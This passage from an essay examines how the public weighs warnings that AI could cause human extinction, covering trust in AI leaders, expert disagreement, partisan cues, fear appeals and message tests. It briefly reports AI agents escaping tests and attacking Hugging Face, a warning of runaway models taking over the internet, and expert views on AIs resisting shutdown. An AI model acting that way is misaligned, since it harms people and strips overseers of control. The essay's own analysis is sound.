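The third premise is open to question. Arms manufacturers advertise how destructive their products are, but airlines don't advertise the risk of a crash, and AI companies sell mostly to people who want help with office work. Fear can also cost a company money, for instance if voters demand a halt to its research.

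The larger gap in the critics' argument is that people can benefit from a warning without giving it for that reason. Dentists earn money by telling patients they have cavities, but some of those patients do have cavities. To show that AI leaders give the warning because they benefit from it, critics need to show that the leaders would be just as likely to give it if they didn't believe it.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes AI could end humanity. If 60% of executives who believe it would say so in public, and so would 30% of those who don't, hearing the warning should raise her estimate to 67%. If both groups were equally likely to give the warning, her estimate should stay at 50%. But if the executive makes a sacrifice that 10% of believers would make and only 1% of non-believers would, her estimate should rise from 50% to 91%. This is why people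 who reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing focus on what those who warn have given up.

An employee who resigns gives up a salary and no longer has a job that depends on sales, although he may keep shares or enjoy the attention. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he also vouched for other people's sincerity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Coxon was accusing these companies of recklessness, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that their warnings are marketing. Executives can't be knowingly risking people's lives if they privately think there is no danger.

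Calls for slower development are weaker evidence, because people can make them without acting on them. If every company slowed down together, the leading ones would keep their lead. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the Politico poll, points out that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might look like collusion under American competition law. A cynical executive could therefore ask for a slowdown he never expected to happen. Kommersant also reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ruled out listing the company's shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. That decision could be expensive, but companies postpone listings for many reasons and don't always announce the real one.

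Political spending makes it harder to defend the claim that AI leaders warn of danger to get strict rules that keep out competitors. Birnbaum reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen have put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates friendly to AI and lobbying for light regulation. People who wanted strict rules would be unlikely to fund lobbying against them. But the spending also gives listeners a reason to doubt how seriously OpenAI's leadership takes its own warnings.

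Scientists outside the companies are a bigger problem for the argument that the warnings are marketing. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. They may have other interests, such as research funding or public attention, but they don't need to make a company's model look powerful. A listener who ignored every executive would still have to explain why so many academics in the AI Impacts surveys gave extinction or disempowerment a serious chance. The marketing argument may be a good reason to give little weight to what executives say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

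### Believing people one doesn't trust

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 45% of respondents had no trust in them at all, 29% answered "not so much", 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot. But Landymore reports that only 26% of respondents in Politico's poll that month thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt.

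The two results are compatible, since a patient may believe a surgeon who admits to leaving a sponge inside her and trust him less because of it. Quinnipiac didn't ask what people trusted AI leaders to do, so respondents may have been thinking about greed or carelessness as much as lying. CBS News and YouGov asked a more specific question, and CBS News reports that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own.

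Many people are both distrustful and worried. That 74% and the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must have given both answers. They may be worried partly because of their distrust, since a dangerous technology is more frightening when the people who control it seem dishonest.

Landymore goes too far in concluding from Politico's figures that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". People who reject the marketing explanation may have no idea what the leaders believe, or may think the leaders are sincere but wrong. They may also have been worried about AI before any of the leaders spoke.

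It's unclear which people the public has in mind when it says it distrusts "leaders of AI companies". In a poll of about 1,800 people published by an advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), 44% had no opinion of Altman, 30% viewed him unfavourably and 26% favourably. Only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and 49% viewed him unfavourably. Some people who say they distrust AI leaders may therefore be judging Zuckerberg, who is much better known for social media than for warnings about extinction.

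Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories, after adjusting for how well people know them. Trust in the industry has fallen since October 2025, while reported use has kept rising. People seem able to think a chatbot works well while distrusting the company behind it, much as Hovland and his colleagues would expect.

Quoting other people's warnings may not do much to persuade the public. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a first round of tests in which the consultancy told people to worry about catastrophic AI risks because others had warned about them. Engagious concluded that this had not made a plausible case. People may have distrusted those giving the warnings, but they may also have wanted to hear how a catastrophe would happen. They supported the policies Engagious described, such as mandatory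 incident reporting, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

### When experts contradict each other

Trusting experts is of limited help when they disagree as much as they do about AI. At the extremes Field cites, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it at effectively zero. A member of the public can't tell who is right by comparing their qualifications.

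*Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) examines how people explain disputes between experts. People may decide that some of the experts are biased or incompetent, or that the subject is so complicated that competent, honest people can differ. Experts lose credibility when people blame bias or incompetence, but lose little when people blame the complexity of the subject.

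People also dislike disagreement more than vagueness. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), Smithson found that people preferred two sources who gave the same vague answer to two who gave precise but contradictory ones, and thought the sources who agreed were more credible. This suggests that two researchers would seem more believable if both put the risk "between 1% and 30%" than if one said 1% and the other said 30%.

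Conflicting health advice seems to make people doubt other health advice too. Nagler's *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014) used a survey of 631 Americans. Those who had seen more contradictory news about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about nutrition and more likely to think that scientists keep changing their minds. People with those beliefs were more doubtful about advice that scientists hardly dispute, such as eating vegetables. A survey can't show which came first, but Nagler and colleagues later found a similar carry-over in an experiment that randomly assigned people to read conflicting or consistent health news. If warnings about AI work the same way, a public dispute about extinction could weaken belief in warnings about biased decisions, which have far better evidence.

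The way journalists present dissent can affect how certain readers are about a finding and how much they think experts agree. In *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, Corbett and Durfee (2004) gave students different versions of a newspaper story about Antarctic ice. Students were more certain that the climate was warming when the story put the finding in the context of earlier research than when it included a scientist who disputed it. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) found that readers can misjudge a consensus even when they have the numbers. He told people how many economists on a panel held each view. When he added one comment from each side, people saw less difference between questions on which the panel largely agreed and questions on which it was split.

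With climate change, quoting one expert from each side makes a small minority look like half the field. AI researchers are divided, and quoting one from each side can instead overstate the risk. A listener who splits the difference between Yampolskiy and LeCun ends up near 50%, five times the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. Another listener might conclude from the same two quotations that nobody knows anything, and stop listening.

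### Why AI experts disagree

Field tried to find out which beliefs explain these numbers. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
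| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups disagree most about whether the risks are overstated and whether an off switch would work. They are much closer on whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. Many academics and engineers apparently accept that an AI might resist being turned off, but think people would still manage to turn it off. Answers about the off switch also varied with whether people wanted artificial general intelligence. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it.

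Field attributes some of the disagreement to unfamiliarity with the concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would try to do some of the same things to achieve them, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of the term, which is impossible if the 63% is right.) The least worried experts knew the fewest such terms, and he thinks explaining the concepts should come first.

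That may be right, but the cause could run the other way, because people who find a subject unconvincing don't usually learn its vocabulary. Sceptics of astrology probably don't know its terms well either. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about the technical side of machine learning, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from a fellowship that Field belonged to, and a different ten could easily have produced different averages. Each camp can accuse the other of lacking the relevant competence, which is awkward for the public.

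### Politicians as sources

Most people don't follow arguments about off switches, but they know which politicians they like. An elite cue lets them borrow an opinion from someone whose values they share. Barber and Pope tested how far this goes in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using issues on which Donald Trump had at various times supported both liberal and conservative positions. Telling Republicans that he held the conservative position increased their support for it, and telling other Republicans that he held the liberal position increased support for that one.

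An issue becomes partisan when prominent politicians take opposite sides and the news reports it. Their most attentive supporters follow first, and eventually people use their view of the issue to show which side they are on. People can also react against the other party's leaders. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans became sceptical about climate change partly because news stories so often showed Democrats warning about it.

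Fear of AI was not confined to Democrats in 2023. Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports on a May Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,415 adults, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports on a July YouGov survey of 1,001. The table compares both surveys with Politico's poll, though each pollster worded its questions differently.

| Poll | People who saw a threat to humanity | Republican side | Democratic side |
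|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Trump and Biden voters | 70% | 60% |
| YouGov for Axios, July 2023 | Republicans and Democrats | about 75% | about 75% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Trump and Harris voters | 60% | 70% |

The reversal is in the same direction as the split between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's own series. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, as The Blaze reports. These opposing messages came too late to have created the gap, because YouGov had already found in early 2026 that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race. Trump's earlier support for the industry and Democrats' dislike of the technology executives around him might have contributed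 to the gap.

Voters seem able to reject a ban on AI without denying that it is dangerous. In Politico's poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed somewhat on pausing development, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters supported. Republicans and Democrats differ at least as much in their general opinion of AI. Fox News found that 53% of Republicans, and 57% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, had a favourable view of it, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

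Some Republicans, such as Ted Cruz, are also alarmed about AI, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined a Washington forum on AI with Sanders in September. In his speech there, Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", according to Common Dreams. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, Bannon's presence should do more to persuade Republicans than anything Sanders says about Trump.

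Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Germany, Spain, France and Canada. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but political differences were easier to see in the United States. We would expect this if cues from American leaders influence opinion, though Americans divide by party on most things.

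### Too many warnings

Hearing the extinction claim repeatedly may make people find it more credible (the illusory truth effect), but repeated warnings can also wear them out. This warning fatigue comes from the sheer number of warnings, even if every one is justified. It differs from the "cry wolf" effect, in which warnings that turn out to be false make people doubt later ones. Both can occur alongside the illusory truth effect, since a listener may find a claim more familiar while losing patience with the person who makes it.

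Tornado warnings provide the best evidence, because the United States issues thousands of them and about three quarters are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. In areas where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings with no tornado) was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more, presumably because fewer people had taken shelter.

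Surveys that ask people what they do have produced mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such relationship among 4,162 residents of the Southeast. The number of warnings made no difference either, which counts against the idea that people simply tire of them. The residents also thought warnings were more accurate than they are, which means many of the false alarms can't have left much of an impression.

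LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) helps explain why the effect of false alarms is hard to establish. In their experiment, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of frost, participants were more willing to follow the advice and made better decisions.

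People may be less forgiving of false alarms about AI than about tornadoes. Going down to the basement takes a family half an hour, while halting AI research could require a country to give up a great deal. Tornado warnings also come from one official service with a long record, while AI warnings come from hundreds of people. A listener who remembers only that "they" predicted disaster may hold one person's mistake against all the others.

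### What counts as a false alarm about AI

A warning can be proven wrong only if it names an event and a date. If someone says that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and people are still alive in 2031, that person was wrong. Someone who says only that AI could kill everyone one day can't be proven wrong in this way, but can't build a record of being right either.

A warning is harder to test against what happens when it is given as a probability. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10% within a decade, so survival could still be nearly 90% likely. Suppose a woman thinks the risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If the decade passes safely, the weight she gives to the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If the higher figure were 90%, that weight should fall to about 9%. A safe decade would therefore be strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain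 disaster, but hardly any evidence against Hubinger's estimate.

Some warnings are also conditional. If a scientist says that AI will be catastrophic unless governments intervene, and they do intervene, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't count against her, but her warning may still look like a false alarm. In the years before 1 January 2000, programmers worked to correct the way computers stored dates. When little went wrong that day, many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated.

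If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to remember it, so every such warning whose date has passed will look like a false alarm. The public can judge the speakers only on smaller predictions. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have brought up the episode ever since. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, counts in favor of people who had warned that AI agents might escape from their tests.

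Public trust may soon face a harder test. Kommersant reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic feared that within six to twelve months a "swarm" of runaway models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reported warning specifies an event and a period, but only as a possibility. If the year passes without such an attack, Amodei can fairly reply that he never said it would happen, but people who already distrust him are unlikely to accept that.

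## What risk communication research recommends

Journalists who report the extinction claim usually want readers to understand it, while campaigners usually want readers to act on it. Researchers have studied both aims, and a message can achieve one without the other.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. She reads an accurate article about the latest AI Impacts survey, learns that the median researcher says 10%, and lowers her own estimate to 25%. The article worked if the writer wanted to inform her, but it may have made her less likely to sign a petition, if that was his goal.

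The two aims also need different measures of success, because understanding and action can each occur without the other. To find out whether an article informed people, a researcher can ask them what event the experts were describing, how likely the experts thought it was and how much they disagreed. To find out whether it persuaded people, the researcher can count signatures, calls to politicians or votes, or ask people what they intend to do.

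"There is a 10% chance of catastrophe" and "there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens" contain the same information, but the first can make the risk seem larger. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on how to judge arguments that an AI system is safe, recommends the first version because the second may encourage people to take more risks. That makes sense if the writer wants people to be careful, but a writer who only wants to inform them could give both.

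### Threat and efficacy

A warning about extinction is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Several theories from health psychology hold that people who hear a fear appeal judge how bad the threat is, how likely it is to affect them, and whether anything can be done about it. This last judgement, called efficacy, depends on whether they think they can do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether they think it would help (response efficacy). For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting would protect his lungs but also sure that he can't quit.

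Fear appeals work on average, but their effect is modest. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people, comparing those who saw a frightening message with those who saw a milder one or none. On measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw the frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to what it recommended. The average person in that group was therefore closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

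Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they told people they could do something about the threat, and 0.21 when they didn't. Messages that offered no remedy still worked, although some theorists had predicted that they would backfire.

Experiments that varied the efficacy statement directly are better evidence than comparisons between studies with and without one, because those studies may differ in other ways. In Wong and Cappella's smoking experiment, with almost 280 people in each comparison, the effect was 0.81 with a strong efficacy message and −0.01 without one. But in Wurtele and Maddux's much smaller study of exercise, the message with no efficacy statement worked best.

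Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to help beyond a certain point. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. If this applies to AI, campaigners gain little by describing human extinction in detail.

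Most of this research is about health, and the average participant was under 23. Smokers can lower their own risk of cancer by quitting, but one person acting alone can do little to lower their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Signing a petition is easy and only has to be done once, which should help. Fear appeals had an effect size of 0.43 when they recommended a one-time action and 0.21 when they recommended a repeated one. The weak point is response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action will work. A campaigner can truthfully tell voters that 86% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll wanted independent safety standards, so they wouldn't be alone in asking for them, but has no evidence that their signatures would prevent extinction.

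The meta-analysis measured whether people moved towards the recommended attitude or action, but not whether they came to think the threat was more likely, which matters for public belief. A voter could sign a petition on AI risk because it seems a sensible precaution, without thinking a catastrophe any more likely.

Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone. She thought that teaching people the skills they need to change their behaviour would usually work better, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). For AI, that might mean showing people how to question a candidate about AI policy.

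### Stating uncertainty

Journalists and scientists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". Another read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". These were their average ratings of trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

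| How the text described the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| In words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, expressing uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while giving a range lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the source fell slightly with words (−0.21) and hardly changed with a range (−0.03). Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough to stop people from seeing an admission of uncertainty as incompetence. They recommend giving a best estimate with a range beside it.

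In another experiment, readers of the BBC News website randomly saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. The versions gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The 1,531 readers who answered a short survey trusted the figure about equally in all three versions. The range made them see the figure as less certain, but the word "estimated" made no reliable difference. A newspaper that writes "an estimated 10% chance" of extinction has therefore probably not told its readers much about how uncertain the figure is.

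Estimates about AI have much wider ranges than most official statistics. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. But a wide range may not make people trust an estimate less. One of the unemployment experiments described a fall of 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, where the top figure is almost 13 times the bottom one, and this didn't significantly reduce trust in the number.

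These results may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, the experiments concerned facts about the past and present, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. Second, the ranges described how precisely statisticians had measured something, whereas the range for AI reflects disagreement among experts. Smithson's work suggests that people dislike disagreement more than vagueness, so a range of expert opinions might reduce trust more than a margin of error would.

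But leaving out the range also has risks. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may react badly if they feel misled by an uncertain estimate that the media reported as certain. For example, the AI Impacts median went from 5% to 10% between two surveys. Someone who had taken the 5% as fact might well conclude that the experts don't know what they are doing, but would have less reason to be surprised if they had known that the earlier answers ran from 0% to 70%.

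### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues set out to persuade, as the the phrase "public mobilization" in their title indicates. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 election.

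The test used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and least compelling.

In a method pollsters call maximum difference scaling, people pick the most and least compelling of several messages. For example, a man sees one message each about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between messages, leaving only the order of children and inequality unknown.

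The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. With 1,063 people, each message came up about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as most compelling 700 times and as least compelling 1,050 times, its score would be −0.1.

This method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people have to choose between messages. If they were asked to rate each message from 1 to 5, many would give nearly all of them a 4.

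Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. Trippenbach and colleagues claim in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

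With only three messages per theme, one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. A one-line story about a chatbot therapist did this to the mental health theme, which would have scored about zero without it. The messages about children had the most consistent scores. The division into themes may also have lowered the score for existential risk. An engineered disease is one of the usual extinction scenarios, but a message about it could have been classified under weapons of mass destruction.

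The scores compare the messages only with each other. Respondents had to choose the most and least compelling of the four messages on their screen, even if all four would persuade them to sign a petition or none would. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but to show that, they would need to compare how many people act after reading a message about extinction with how many act after reading no message.

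The test also didn't measure whether people believed the messages. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone might choose the extinction message as the least compelling because he thinks a petition wouldn't help. The problem would then be low response efficacy, which a better message might fix.

We also don't know whether the winning theme would lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

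Trippenbach and colleagues take the extinction claim seriously themselves. They hope that voters worried about jobs or children will demand safety testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, and that these rules will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Anyone whose aim is to inform could also object that a mother who supports an audit law to protect her children may never learn that the people promoting it mainly want to prevent human extinction. The paper states this motive openly, but an advertisement based on the paper might leave it out.

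### Is it fear of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think that messages about extinction do badly partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people anxious, and that people then protect themselves by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. Their other two explanations are that people underestimate exponential growth and that nobody has personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. They call the application of such theories to AI "inferential" because they have no experiment that tests it.

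Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested the theory on other topics. It predicts that people will resist a message about death at first and respond better after a delay. In studies that measured the response on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, and other messages had an effect of 0.34. The researchers treated two results as different only if their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. These intervals, 0.04 to 0.27 and 0.25 to 0.44, overlapped slightly, so the researchers counted the prediction as unsupported.

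That verdict may be too harsh, because two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. A rough direct comparison of these two gives a P value of about 0.02. But Tannenbaum and colleagues report that a regression analysis agreed with their verdict, and messages that mention death may differ from the rest in other ways. Even if the difference is real, the messages that mentioned death still moved people in the intended direction. This result falls short of supporting the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the extinction claim.

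Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence also fits the theory poorly. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, yet that theme did better than existential risk. Children was one of the two best themes, although focus group participants kept bringing up two teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues even cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion, which they explain by saying that viewers could connect it with Hiroshima and the Second World War. That is reasonable, but if familiarity is the important factor, fear of death explains little.

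The events of September 2026 count against the strongest version of the theory, that people automatically turn away from reminders of death. If they did, Jacob Coxon's post probably would not have reached 100 million views. The paper's claim that warnings of extinction had mobilised no one also looks weaker now that senators have responded by proposing to ban or pause AI development.

What happened in September is much weaker evidence against the ranking of the six themes. Viewing a warning isn't the same as signing a petition, and the share of Americans who saw AI as having a negative impact rose by only three points. Besides mentioning death, Coxon named the companies responsible, and he wrote two months after AI agents had attacked a real company, which gave people something concrete to picture. If abstraction was the problem, both would have made his warning more effective. A message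 about jobs might have spread even further that month. Trippenbach and colleagues could find out whether the ranking has changed by repeating the test with the same 18 messages.

### The Harvard talk

Trippenbach and colleagues used "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", a blunt reminder of death, as an example of a message that people would probably dismiss. Nate Soares later came to Harvard, on 11 March 2026, to discuss the book with that title, and few people in the audience seem to have dismissed the message.

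Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models will understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of them.

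The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look much larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

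| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers and experts had similar estimates before the talk, so the talk created a gap between them. Newcomers may have heard good arguments that experts already knew, or experts may have been better at spotting weaknesses in the arguments. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

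Kestin and Soares calculate that a tendency to move upwards would make the results 3,734 times as likely as an equal chance of moving up or down would, so chance is a poor explanation. But the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of repetition, or of people sensing what the speaker hoped they would say. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that last problem but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced.

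Soares co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he has an interest in the result, although he and Kestin are open about most of the study's weaknesses.

It is also unclear whether the event achieved either aim, because nobody tested what the audience had understood or recorded what they did next. Their average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but that is an improvement only if their estimates also became more accurate, which nobody can check yet. A better study would invite twice as many people as the room can hold, choose the audience by lottery, and send the same survey to those who got in and those who didn't, that evening and again a month later. The survey could test understanding with a few questions about the arguments on each side, and measure action with a link to a petition.

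### Rewriting a headline

Consider the headline "Experts warn of AI doom". An editor who wants to inform readers could replace it with this headline and subheading:

> **Typical AI researcher sees a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity or leaves it permanently powerless**
>
> Answers to a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, which set no deadline, varied widely: a quarter said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more

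The new version names the outcome because "doom" is ambiguous, although no experiment has shown that the word itself misleads readers. The headline has to mention both extinction and powerlessness because one survey question covered both, and nobody can tell how much of the 10% belongs to each. The editor should not explain in the article that "AI doom" was the wrong phrase, since that would repeat it.

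The time span is hard to report because the researchers who answered weren't given one. Adding "this century" would make the headline neater but false. Saying that there was no deadline at least discourages readers from assuming that the experts meant the next five years. An editor who wants a date could use Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, but that is one person's opinion and covers only extinction.

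A number replaces "warn" because numbers reduced misreadings in the climate experiments. The article itself could add that the number implies a 90% chance that AI does neither.

A named survey with a date replaces "experts." The name lets readers judge the source and notice if next week's article about a 10% risk relies on the same survey. The date matters because the researchers answered 19 months before the attack on Hugging Face, and their views may have changed since.

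The disagreement appears as a range beside the best estimate, the format van der Bles and colleagues recommend. Readers learn more from this range than they would from two quotations from opposite extremes.

The new headline gives readers nothing to do, which is a weakness if the article is meant to persuade. In that case, research on efficacy suggests adding a specific, one-time action and a reason to think it would help. A reporter can partly address the problem by describing what measures governments are considering and how strong the evidence is that those measures would work.

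The editor would object that the old headline has five words and the new one has 17. Drew Spartz's video took off only after he put "murder" in the title, and fewer people may click on a headline about the typical answer to a survey. A newspaper could test this by showing each version to a random half of its readers, counting the clicks, and asking some of the readers the next day what the experts had predicted. It should also ask people who saw the headline but didn't click, because most of them will only ever read the headline.
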